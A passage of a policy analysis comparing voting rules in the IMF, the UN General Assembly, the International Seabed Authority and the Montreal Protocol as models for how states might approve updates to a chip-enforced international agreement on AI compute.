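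The best practical reason for using GDP is that governments already publish it, the IMF already compares it across countries, and a state cannot raise it much by buying chips. Weighting votes by GDP would therefore avoid rewarding states for buying chips or punishing them for declaring fewer than they have. GDP may also be a rough guide to which countries could build large data centres later. India, Germany and Japan have little compute now, but an agreement would be weaker if they stayed out.

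China would be unlikely to accept the present IMF shares. At an 85% threshold, the United States could block any change to the rules on its chips, while China would need the support of members with another 9% of the votes. China would have a veto of its own only if the threshold were above 93.9%. If the formula were applied in full, both countries would have just under 14% of the votes, and a threshold of 87% would give a veto to each of them and to no other single state. China would need a much higher threshold under compute weights, so up-to-date economic weights could satisfy both leading AI powers without requiring near-unanimity.

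Voting by economic weight would disadvantage nearly every other state. India, with 3.5%, would be far from a veto, and African states could not reach one even as a bloc. These states might accept this in a fund that lends them money they could not raise elsewhere. A chip agreement would have to offer them something comparable, such as access to compute or to the most capable models.

Slow changes in voting weights could also have a different effect in a chip agreement. In the IMF, they protect the United States, Europe and Japan, whose share of the world economy has been falling. If AI made the American economy grow much faster than others, American votes would lag behind American output. Slow changes would then protect the countries falling behind, and the United States would be the member complaining that the formula was out of date.

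A slow vote on the rules themselves would do more damage. The 2010 reform waited five years for American acceptance, but the old quotas stayed in force and the IMF kept lending. A chip ruleset that expires after three months would have run out about twenty times in that period.

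## The UN General Assembly on AI: one state, one vote

In November 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly and its committees, so the United States has the same voting power as Tuvalu. The 54 African countries together have 28% of the votes in the General Assembly, compared with 6.5% in the IMF.

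All 193 UN members sit on the Second Committee, which handles economic and financial matters and approved the draft. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, while Russian reports give 42. Парламентская газета's *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico and Qatar among the states that voted in favour. Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay voted against, and Zambia abstained. The same 193 states were due to consider the draft in the full Assembly in December.

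### What the states disagreed about

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024 without a vote. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 states backed the text, according to UN News' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). China co-sponsored it. The resolution called for safe and trustworthy AI that respects human rights and narrows the gap in access to technology between rich and poor countries.

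That agreement did not last. In 2025 the Assembly set up an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance that is open to all governments. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. A United Nations record of the meeting quotes the American delegate as objecting "with sovereignty in mind".

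The November draft supports the panel and the dialogue and affirms the UN's central coordinating role in discussions of AI. It also calls for technology transfer, "digital sovereignty" and help for poorer countries, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft.

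Most of the stated objections were about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance there. Canada called its objections mainly procedural. The United States made a more substantial complaint, that the text favoured some technologies over others. Russia had already removed some disputed passages after other delegations raised complaints, including that the draft focused too much on open-source technology.

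Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, gives a different explanation in Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). He says the supporters want to build their digital future without dictates from a few countries and corporations, and accuses Western governments of using pretexts to delay decisions. Earlier votes give some reason to take the procedural objections seriously. A United Nations voting list shows that only Argentina and the United States voted against a text on information technology for development in the same committee a year earlier. Western governments other than the United States had been willing to support such texts until Russia drafted one on AI.

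The November vote is therefore weak evidence of how states would vote on a limit on training runs. Norway voted against the Russian draft, but two months earlier it and Finland had launched an appeal for tests of frontier AI before release and for work towards an international institution. Twenty-two leaders supported the appeal. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the United States, China and Britain did not sign it.

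### Why a resolution does not bind

The UN Charter gives every member of the General Assembly one vote. Ordinary questions need a majority of the members present and voting. Important questions listed in the Charter, including the budget, the admission of new members and recommendations on peace and security, need two-thirds. Committees decide everything by simple majority.

Members who abstain do not count as voting. In November, 136 states voted yes or no, so 69 votes were enough to pass the draft. It received 79, which would have fallen short of the 91 needed for a two-thirds majority.

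Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, but an Assembly resolution on AI is only a recommendation, whatever majority it gets. The Charter lets the Assembly discuss almost anything and advise governments, but it can bind them mainly on the UN's own affairs. The Assembly can also open negotiations on a treaty, which then binds only the states that ratify it. The UN's founders gave the power to issue binding orders on peace and security to the Security Council, which has fifteen members. Five of them, China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, each have a veto.

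The budget is the main exception. In 1985 the United States paid a quarter of the UN's regular budget but had only one of the 159 votes on how to spend it. Congress passed the Kassebaum–Solomon amendment, which would cut the American contribution to 20% unless the UN weighted budget votes by what each member paid. The Assembly refused, but in December 1986 it agreed to a procedure for reaching consensus on the budget before voting, which gave the United States much of the control it wanted. A large compute holder in a chip agreement would have similar leverage, because it could withhold its data centres.

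### If the same majority could sign an update

Suppose all 193 UN members joined a chip agreement and each held one signing key. Under a k-of-n rule, abstentions and absences have the same effect as votes against, so the 79 states in the November majority would no longer be a majority. They are 41% of the membership and would be 18 signatures short of the 97 needed for a simple majority and 50 short of the 129 needed for two-thirds.

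Other recent votes had different results. In 2024 the Second Committee voted 125 to 9 to approve a text on tax cooperation that Nigeria introduced for the African Group, according to the United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*. In November 2026 the committee approved texts on trade and on sand and dust storms by much larger margins than the AI draft. The United States objected to all five texts in this table.

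| Text | For | Against | Assembly's ordinary rule | Half of all members (97) | Two-thirds of all members (129) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance, 2026 | 79 | 57 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Members of the AI panel, 2026 | 117 | 2 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Tax cooperation, 2024 | 125 | 9 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Trade and development, 2026 | 134 | 3 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Sand and dust storms, 2026 | 179 | 3 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

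With one vote per state, even a high threshold would not let the United States block a change alone. At 85%, the threshold that gives it a veto in the IMF, a change would need 165 signatures, and the text on sand and dust storms had 179. A single state could block a change only if all 193 had to sign.

Governments can readily support these resolutions, however, because the texts oblige them to do very little. Some that support a recommendation might refuse to accept the same rules if chips enforced them. A state whose hospitals and banks run on American cloud services would think harder about helping to outvote the United States if the result could shut down the chips behind those services, and the US government would lobby harder.

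The Assembly's counting method would be difficult to build into a chip. To ignore abstentions, a device would need to know how many states had voted against, and an operator that wanted the update could leave those votes out of the file. UN officials could instead count the votes and sign the result with one key, so that the Assembly acted as a single approver. The 79 votes would then have been enough, but anyone who controlled that key could install a ruleset that nobody had voted for.

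The Russian draft is also limited to civilian uses of AI. A chip agreement would have to address military uses too, because a cap on training runs would stop an army's model as readily as a company's unless the members exempted military chips. In 2025, the United States and Russia both voted against an Assembly resolution on military AI. The American delegation warned that it could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Unlike that resolution, which could not have stopped any computing jobs, a signed ruleset could stop thousands.

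### The case for an equal vote

Many governments from the Global South said what they wanted when the Assembly met in September 2026, and *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their statements. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said AI would affect every state and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Before the November vote, Cuba similarly said that developing countries needed a meaningful role in setting the rules as well as in using the technology.

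Both rely on the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and the risks from AI extend well beyond the countries with data centres.

If everyone affected should have an equal say, though, then India should have about five thousand times as many votes as Barbados. Justifying one vote per state also requires sovereign equality, the first principle in the UN Charter. On this view, each state is a separate political community, and a large state has no more right to make rules for a small one than the small one has to make rules for it.

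But sovereign equality is hard to reconcile with majority rule once a vote can be enforced. If no state may make rules for another, then 97 states may not make rules for the other 96, and the principle supports a veto for every state. The United States cited sovereignty when it opposed the scientific panel. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the Assembly that each nation has the right to shape its own AI models and strategies. A majority that held the signing keys could take that right away. The conflict rarely arises in the Assembly today because an outvoted state can ignore a resolution on AI.

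Another argument is that most states have so far been left out of AI governance. In 2024, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI reported that 118 of the 193 UN members, mostly from the Global South, were party to none of seven major AI governance initiatives. Mills links this finding to the pressure behind the November vote. With one vote each, those 118 states could pass a change by simple majority but would be 11 votes short of two-thirds. The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue have since given them a place in the discussion, but neither can limit anyone's AI. Nor could the other institutions the advisory body proposed, which included a fund, a standards exchange and a UN office for AI.

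Some African governments also claim a say because of what they supply. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, tied Africa's part in making the rules to its critical minerals, and the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to minerals including cobalt. This argument is closer to the creditors' argument in the IMF than to sovereign equality. It would give the Congo a larger claim than Barbados and would not help a poor state without minerals.

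Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, made the argument that bears most directly on chips. He told the Security Council that Pakistan takes seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He worried that a few countries or companies would end up controlling access to the technology.

Suppose, for example, that members agree to stop all training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and one American company has already trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶. The rule is the same for everyone, but the company keeps its model and can keep selling access to it. A developer in Pakistan that reaches the limit ten years later is not allowed to train a rival. If votes are allocated by compute held, the United States can keep the limit in place as long as it suits American companies. With equal votes, countries that started later could loosen the limit, or agree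 to renew it only if the company shared access to its model.

This argument is stronger for chip-enforced rules than for an ordinary treaty, because a state with no chip industry could not escape an unfair limit by withdrawing.

None of these speakers asked for a binding majority vote on AI limits. Mottley asked for an opportunity to shape the rules, which negotiations open to all states could provide. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, went further and called for a UN convention, but it would bind only the states that ratified it.

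### Small states, blocs and patrons

Equal votes let a very small part of humanity outvote the rest. The 97 least populous UN members have less than 4% of the world's people, and together they could pass any change that needed a simple majority.

Those 97 states are unlikely to act together, because they include Belarus and Nicaragua, which co-sponsored the Russian draft, as well as Norway, New Zealand, Paraguay and Switzerland, which voted against it. Seven of the draft's supporters (China, India, Brazil, Russia, Mexico, Egypt and Iran) have more than 40% of the world's people, so the November majority did not consist mainly of tiny states. But the supporters' share of the machines that a chip rule would restrict is far smaller than their share of the people it would protect. They have at most about 28% of the compute acquired since 2022, because the United States has the rest.

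A more practical danger is that powerful states would gain control of weaker states' votes. A vote counts just as much when a state casts it for a patron, and poor states may ask for little in return. Compute holders could offer chips, a data centre or access to a model they don't sell to everyone. China already offers developing countries AI training and technical resources, according to Mills. That may be ordinary aid, but it could also win votes.

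The k of n rule would make it easier to buy a blocking group than a majority. If a change needs 129 signatures out of 193, opponents need only 65 states not to sign. A government that would be embarrassed to vote openly against a popular safety rule could let the deadline pass and cite legal delays. Whoever paid it not to sign could easily check that it hadn't, because each signature matches a public key. Publishing the signatures would expose some of these deals, but states may also fail to sign for many innocent reasons.

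Under compute weights and a simple majority, the United States could pass changes without partners, so it would not need to buy votes. Under equal votes it would need partners, and it might have to offer them something they value, such as the access to AI that many of them asked for in September. For a poor state, some of what critics call vote-buying would be the main benefit of having a vote.

Rich countries form blocs too. The EU's 27 members have 14% of the votes in the Assembly but less than 5% of the world's AI compute. If all of them voted in line with Ireland's statement in November, they cast almost half of the votes against the Russian draft. European governments might therefore prefer equal votes to votes weighted by compute, even though they usually defend weighted voting in the IMF.

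### Limits that other states would pay for

Compute holders' most serious objection to one vote per state is that states without chips could impose limits while giving up little themselves. They base much of their case for a veto on this.

But governments in the Global South speak as if limits have downsides. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", and listed health, education and farming among the things AI could improve. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer and affordable access. Countries short of doctors and teachers may lose more from a delay in useful AI than countries with plenty of both. If these speeches are a guide, a majority under equal voting would be more likely to demand wider access than to shut down frontier research.

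That should reassure the compute holders only a little. The majority could exempt anyone still catching up, so that the limits applied only to the leaders. It could also allow the leaders to train only if they shared the results. The United States can decline the Russian draft's call for technology transfer. But if a majority wrote the same demand into chip-enforced rules, American data centres might have to meet it before starting their next large training run.

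People who want strict limits for safety have a different reason for concern, because a majority that cares mainly about access could raise a limit too early or let a strict ruleset expire. Nigeria and other states that doubt the danger would have as much say as those that fear it. Equal votes would take power from the states with the most to gain from racing ahead, but wouldn't necessarily give it to states that want to slow down.

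The compute holders could also stay out. In 2017, a UN conference voted 122 to 1 to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations, and none has joined since. The treaty's supporters hope it will make the weapons less acceptable over time, and a treaty on AI might have a similar effect. That would help a chip agreement less, because its rules would not apply to the data centres of states that stayed out.

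### A divided majority

The Global South would not vote as a bloc on a chip ruleset. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told the Assembly that government control of AI would give some people power to limit what everyone else could create, and he promised not to regulate in advance. Paraguay voted against the November draft, while Brazil and Mexico voted for it. Mexico added that others should respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. In Africa, Burkina Faso co-sponsored the draft, Egypt supported it and Zambia abstained.

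These divisions give less reason to fear a permanent majority against the compute holders, but they also make change difficult. At a threshold of two-thirds of all members, the 54 African states would need 11 others to block a proposal. If only half of the African states signed a proposal, it would also need signatures from 102 of the other 139 members, or nearly three-quarters of them.

China has tried to lead this group. Its "Xiong'an Vision" of October 2026 calls for rules centred on the UN and more open-source cooperation with developing countries. Yet one vote per state would give China 0.5% of the votes, compared with about 6% in the IMF and 10% under compute weights. As long as Assembly resolutions are not binding, China gains influence by supporting the majority and risks very little. Its support is therefore almost no guide to whether it would let 97 other governments decide what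 its own data centres may run.

China is also promoting a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Mills describes as a platform for coordinating policy and building technical capacity, particularly in the Global South. An organisation can do both by consensus and leave members free to ignore its advice, so supporting this one does not commit China to accepting a vote that it loses.

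Some of the poorest states might find an equal vote hard to use. Zambia said it abstained in November because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027. Voting on firmware would demand more than attending a conference, because a government would need engineers to read the code and test it on real devices before signing, perhaps every three months. Several states could share a laboratory, but if a compute-holding country paid for it, they would have to decide how far to trust the laboratory's advice on that country's proposals.

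## The International Seabed Authority: equal votes with blocking groups

In the 1970s, half a century before the UN voted on AI, developing countries wanted an equal say over another technology, deep-sea mining. Only a few industrial countries had companies with the money and equipment to try to collect polymetallic nodules, which are lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The nodules lie on the deep ocean floor, mainly in the Pacific between Mexico and Hawaii.

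Most of the nodules lie outside any country's waters. From 1973 to 1982, governments negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which makes the international seabed the common heritage of mankind. Developing countries took this to mean that all states should decide together who could mine it, with one vote each. They also wanted the new International Seabed Authority to have its own mining company, the Enterprise, and private firms to share their technology with it. Production limits would protect countries that mined the same metals on land. The industrial states would have supplied most of the capital and technology, and they feared that a majority of states with no mining companies would set the terms.

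The conference adopted the Convention in 1982 by 130 votes to 4. The United States voted against it, while Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained. Congress had already passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980, which let the American government license seabed mining itself.

By July 1994, 61 states, almost all of them developing countries, had ratified the Convention, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). That was enough to bring the Convention into force in November. The Authority was about to open without most of the countries that could fund it or mine the seabed, so its members would have had equal votes but no mining industry to govern.

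### The settlement of 1994

Governments rewrote the seabed rules in the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*. Each member still has one vote in the Authority's Assembly, where substantive decisions need two-thirds of those voting if members cannot reach consensus. But on financial matters, and on any matter the Council also handles, the Assembly can only vote on the Council's recommendations. If it rejects one, it must send the matter back to the Council, so small states can block a proposal but cannot replace it with their own.

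The Council has 36 members, whom the Assembly elects from five groups:

| Group | Seats | Who can hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 4 | States with more than 2% of world consumption or net imports of the metals |
| Investors | 4 | The eight states that have invested most in seabed mining |
| Exporters | 4 | Major net exporters of the same minerals, at least two of them developing |
| Special interests | 6 | Developing states, including islands, landlocked states and the least developed |
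| Regions | 18 | Members from every region, to balance the Council geographically |

One consumer seat is reserved for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force in November 1994, if that state wants it. That state is the United States, and because the date is fixed, it would keep its claim even if China's economy became larger. Another consumer seat is reserved for the Eastern European state with the largest economy, which is Russia.

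The consumers, investors and exporters each form a chamber. The developing states from the last two groups form a fourth, and any rich countries with regional seats do not belong to a chamber. If the Council cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast and fails if a majority in any one chamber opposes it.

Suppose the Council votes on suspending a mining company's contract, and 15 of the 18 regional members are developing states. The fourth chamber then has 21 members.

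| Chamber | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 3 | 1 |
| Investors | 1 | 3 |
| Exporters | 4 | 0 |
| Developing states | 20 | 1 |
| Regional members outside the chambers | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 6 |

The proposed suspension needs 24 votes and has 30, but it fails because three of the four investors oppose it. If one of those three changed sides, the investors would split two to two and the suspension would pass.

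Blocking this proposal would take 13 votes without chambers, but with them three states, or 8% of the Council, can block it if they sit in the same small chamber. Eleven members of the developing states' chamber could also block it. Under the 1982 text, the most important of the decisions that did not require consensus needed three-quarters of the Council, so a block took ten members, and the consumers and investors together had only eight.

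No state can block this kind of decision alone. The United States would need the support of two of the other three consumers, one of which would probably be Russia.

The Agreement reverses the rule for approving mining plans. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a plan, the Council can reject it only with two-thirds of the votes and a majority in every chamber. Two of the four investors could therefore prevent the rejection of a plan that the other 34 members opposed. If the Council does not decide within the time limit, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. A chip agreement could treat large training runs the same way. Any two members of a four-seat chamber of compute holders could then protect each other's runs if the experts had recommended them.

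The Convention requires the Council to decide the Authority's most important questions by consensus rather than by votes in its chambers. Any of the 36 Council members can therefore block mining rules, the sharing of proceeds or amendments to the seabed provisions by formally objecting. The mining rules are the closest thing the Authority has to a chip's ruleset.

The Authority adopted its first rules for exploration in 2000, but it still has none for commercial mining. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the Council delayed the mining rules again in July 2026. Forty-six countries want a moratorium or a pause, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*, while others are impatient to begin. Under consensus, either side can hold up the rules for as long as it has a member on the Council.

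The negotiators of 1994 expected some delay, so they set a deadline. If a state asks for mining rules on behalf of a company that wants to apply, the Council has two years to finish them. If it misses the deadline, it must consider any pending application even without finished rules. Nauru, a Pacific island state, made such a request in 2021, and the Council missed the deadline in 2023. Members disagree about whether the Council could still refuse an application, but no company has yet submitted one.

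### Whether weighted votes would have brought the United States in

The United States has never joined. Forethought, in its survey of voting structures, explains this by saying that the United States wanted weighted voting and refused to join without it. Voting was certainly one of President Reagan's reasons for rejecting the Convention in 1982. Reagan wanted a decision-making process that fairly reflected American interests, but also had several objections to the substance. The 1994 Agreement dealt with most of these complaints, and with others from industrial states:

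| Complaint about the 1982 text | Change in 1994 |
|---|---|
| The Council's voting rules did not protect the states that would mine | Three investors or three consumers can block a decision |
| A review conference could amend the seabed rules and bind states that disagreed | The conference was dropped, and amendments need consensus in the Council |
| Mining companies had to transfer their technology | Developing states buy it on commercial terms |
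| The Authority could limit production | The limits no longer apply, and subsidies are restricted |
| Members had to help pay for the Enterprise's first mine | They have no duty to finance any of its mines |

The United States could also have vetoed the mining rules alone, because its reserved Council seat would have let it withhold consensus. It would probably have had a veto over the budget too. Any decision that costs money needs a recommendation from a finance committee, which decides matters of substance by consensus. The five largest contributors have seats on that committee as long as the Authority depends on members' contributions.

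The Agreement satisfied the Clinton administration, which signed it in July 1994, sent it to the Senate with the Convention that October, and kept the United States in the Authority as a provisional member until 1998. Presidents Bush and Obama later also supported ratification. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 19 votes to 0 in 2004 and by 17 to 4 in 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it.

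Ratification takes two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can always prevent it. In 2012, 34 Republicans declared that they would vote against the treaty. Opponents disliked giving an international body authority over American activities at sea. They objected to compulsory settlement of disputes, which could let foreign judges rule on American conduct, and to paying other countries, through the Authority, up to 7% of the value of oil and gas from the continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore.

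Extra votes in the Authority would have done little about the last two objections, because the Convention itself sets the payments, and courts and arbitrators settle the disputes. The United States could already have blocked any plan for distributing the money. Some opponents complained that the country would have one vote among more than 160, and a weighted vote might have won over a few of them. But a senator who rejected the Authority's power altogether had little reason to accept it for a larger share of the votes.

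Forethought's explanation therefore fits 1982 better than the years since 1994. It also leaves out the other industrial states. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, China and Russia all joined without weighted votes, and the Authority now has 172 member states, plus the EU and three other members. The 1994 concessions brought in nearly every country with the means to mine, but not the United States, for which negotiators had reserved a seat.

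### Licences under American law

For three decades the American absence mattered little, because nobody was mining. In March 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced that its American subsidiary would apply to mine the international seabed under the 1980 law. Delegates learned of this on the second-to-last day of a Council meeting. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said any unilateral mining would violate international law. In April, President Trump ordered federal agencies to help companies mine under American law, including in international waters.

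Other applicants followed. The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026) reports that companies have sought or obtained American rights to parts of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the main area of interest in the Pacific. Together they are about half as large as the area the Authority has designated for mining there, and some overlap with areas the Authority has already contracted out or reserved to benefit developing countries.

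In September 2026 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) certified The Metals Company's application for an exploration licence, a step towards granting it. Two conservation groups sued, arguing that the agency had withheld documents the public was entitled to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expected a decision on the licence and a commercial mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The American government also awarded exploration leases in November, but these cover an area in US federal waters, where the Authority has no role (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026).

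The Authority has more influence over The Metals Company than over the United States because the company also owns subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga that hold exploration contracts with the Authority. The Council asked its expert commission to investigate whether contractors had broken their obligations. In June 2026 the Nauru subsidiary took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop it from cancelling the contract, as Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reports. The Tonga subsidiary brought a parallel case.

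EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes these as the first cases of their kind before the tribunal's seabed judges. The judges issued temporary orders on 18 July without settling the dispute. Within days, the Council extended the Nauru contract. Under the 1994 Agreement, the Council must grant an extension if a contractor has tried in good faith to meet its obligations but could not get ready to mine for reasons beyond its control.

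At the same meetings, members unanimously reaffirmed that only the Authority may regulate mining on the international seabed. They also discussed asking the tribunal for an advisory opinion on mining by states outside the Convention. A favourable opinion might worry investors and buyers of the metals, but it would not stop American-licensed ships from mining.

The United States may still have some duties under international law. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that the Convention's general duties to prevent pollution and assess environmental harm have become customary law and so also bind non-members. Clouds of sediment from a mine can drift out of the licensed area, so a state cannot confine the damage to that area. Under this argument, the United States would be free to mine but responsible for the harm.

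Slow decisions have added to the pressure on the Authority. The chair of its expert commission reported in July that many contractors had spent far less on exploration than planned, and that they attributed this to the lack of commercial mining rules. A company that cannot get a decision from the Authority has a reason to apply to the US government instead, even if the Authority might eventually have approved its request.

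### Blocking groups in a chip agreement

A chip agreement could have one chamber for the four largest compute holders and others for chip-making countries, developing states and so on. Compute would determine who sat in the first chamber, but each member would have one vote. This would avoid some disputes over counting chips. For example, China's share of the world's compute depends heavily on how it is measured, but China would probably rank second by any measure. The remaining disputes would mostly be over the last seat or two.

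A device counts only signatures, so it could not apply the Authority's rule exactly. With the same 36 seats, it could require 24 signatures, including at least two from each four-seat chamber and 11 from the 21 developing states. The suspension in the example would still fail, since only one investor would have signed. But it would also fail if the other three investors had merely been late, whereas in the Council it would pass, because absent members do not count as opposed.

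The United States and China would each need two partners to block a change in the compute holders' chamber. The 1994 settlement is weak evidence against Aarne and Petrie's expectation that every major state would want its own veto. The Clinton administration accepted that other states could outvote it on matters such as suspending a contract, but it would have had a veto over the mining rules. If a chip agreement copied the whole arrangement, changes to the ruleset would need consensus, and the chambers would decide only lesser matters.

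Consensus would also work worse for chip rules than for seabed mining. The Authority could leave its mining rules unfinished for years because no mine was operating, but a chip's ruleset would need renewal every few months while developers kept training larger models.

As with seabed mining, the states most able to use the technology could stay outside the agreement. An American absence from an AI agreement would be more serious from the start, because most of the world's AI compute is already in the United States. The Authority had three decades before the first American application to mine commercially.

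A state that joined and later left could not escape the rules so quickly. Its existing chips would stay restricted, and only new ones could be made without the mechanism, whereas the Authority cannot disable a mining ship. If the state's compute grew at the recent global rate and none of the restricted chips wore out, they would make up 38% of its total compute after one year and 15% after two.

The negotiators of the 1994 agreement tried to keep it from taking effect without the states that could mine the seabed. It needed 40 members, including at least seven states from a list of early investors in seabed mining, five of them developed. It met that condition in 1996 without the United States. A chip agreement could require its members to hold a certain share of the world's compute, but all countries other than the United States together hold only about 28%. Any higher requirement would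 let the United States keep the agreement from taking effect by not joining.

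## The Montreal Protocol and the Global Environment Facility: two majorities at once

The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least eleven members had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controls. Governments agreed the treaty in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in fridges and aerosol sprays, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Enough countries ratified in time for the treaty to come into force on 1 January 1989.

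Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten the limits on every member, including those that vote against the change. To pass, a proposal must win two majorities at once.

### A count of consumption

The clause is Article 2, paragraph 9, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). It lets members adjust the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. They must have six months' notice of a proposal and must first try to reach consensus. If they failed, the 1987 rule allowed the change to pass with the support of two-thirds of the members voting, provided those in favour accounted for at least half of all members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals.

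The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. To apply its limits, it multiplies the amount of each chemical by an estimate of the harm it does to ozone, so a tonne of one common halon counts as three tonnes of the most familiar CFC. H100-equivalents similarly put different AI chips on one scale. Members report their own figures up to nine months after the end of the year. If a chip agreement allowed the same delay, the world's compute would have roughly doubled by the time the figures arrived.

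New limits bind everyone six months after members receive official notice. But members must amend the treaty to control a new chemical, and an amendment binds only those that ratify it. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which provides the treaty's secretariat, explains the difference in its *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting*. Petrie and Aarne's easier vote for small parameter changes would divide chip updates similarly.

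Few environmental treaties let a majority bind the other members. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) examined 491 procedures for changing such treaties and found that most give every member a veto. Many of the others let an outvoted member opt out. For example, members of the Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals have added 20 substances to its original list. China has accepted 11 of them, India 8 and Australia none. If a chip agreement allowed opt-outs, the objectors' data centres would stay on the old rules.

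Bélanger and Morin also found that treaties whose members differ greatly in power are less likely to have an amendment procedure, and that those with one protect each state's consent more. They infer that dominant states dislike contracts that others can change without them. A chip agreement would be an extreme case, because 72% of the world's compute is in one country.

### The London bargain

Industrial countries used most of the controlled chemicals in 1987, so together they could use the consumption count to block any change. Developing countries had no count of their own. By a rough tally, 23 of the 54 members represented at the London meeting of June 1990 were developing countries. If each member had cast one vote, the other 31 would have needed only five of those 23 to reach two-thirds, and could then have tightened the limits on the remaining 18.

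Three months before the meeting, government lawyers had drafted two possible changes, published in UNEP's *Report of the Legal Draft Group on Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). One kept the consumption count and also required the support of two-thirds of the developing countries voting. The other deleted the consumption count. The report lists no sponsors for the changes, but developing countries stood to gain from either.

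The members adopted neither. The London Amendment, published as UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), kept the overall two-thirds requirement but replaced the consumption count with two majorities, one among the developing countries voting and one among the other members voting. Under the new rule, the 31 in the London tally would have needed the support of twelve developing countries instead of five.

Developing countries had leverage because the two largest, China and India, had not joined. UNEP's head told the meeting that the 60 members accounted for more than 90% of production and consumption, but that two countries still outside had over a third of the world's people. China and India could undo much of what the members achieved if CFC fridges became common in their homes.

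At talks in May, China and the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, also asked for grants on top of existing aid, from a fund that the members would control. One government, unnamed in UNEP's *Report Of The Second Session Of The Third Meeting* (1990), wanted the World Bank to provide the money from its existing resources. Every other delegation that spoke on the issue disagreed.

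The amendment created the Multilateral Fund to pay the agreed extra costs of giving up the chemicals. Industrial countries finance it according to the scale used for UN dues. Some delegations had wanted contributions based on consumption in 1986, which would have charged the heaviest users most. The Fund's first executive committee had seven members from each group. The full membership votes on the Fund by the same double majority as on the limits, so donors can block spending and recipients can block conditions.

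Developing countries kept their right to meet each limit ten years late. They were also promised technology on favourable terms. If a country cannot comply because the promised help fell short, it can say so, and the others may not start proceedings against it until they have considered its case.

In return, they accepted much stricter limits. The original treaty would have halved CFC consumption. The London decisions required countries to end it by 2000, or by 2010 for developing countries, and the amendment added more chemicals. According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), India's delegate said the original text had discriminated against developing countries and the new one met many of their concerns. The Indian and Chinese delegates said they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

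It is hard to say how much the new voting rule contributed to this. Britain offered the Fund at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined, so the money was partly a direct payment for membership. Starting in 1993, the treaty also barred members from selling the controlled chemicals to countries outside it.

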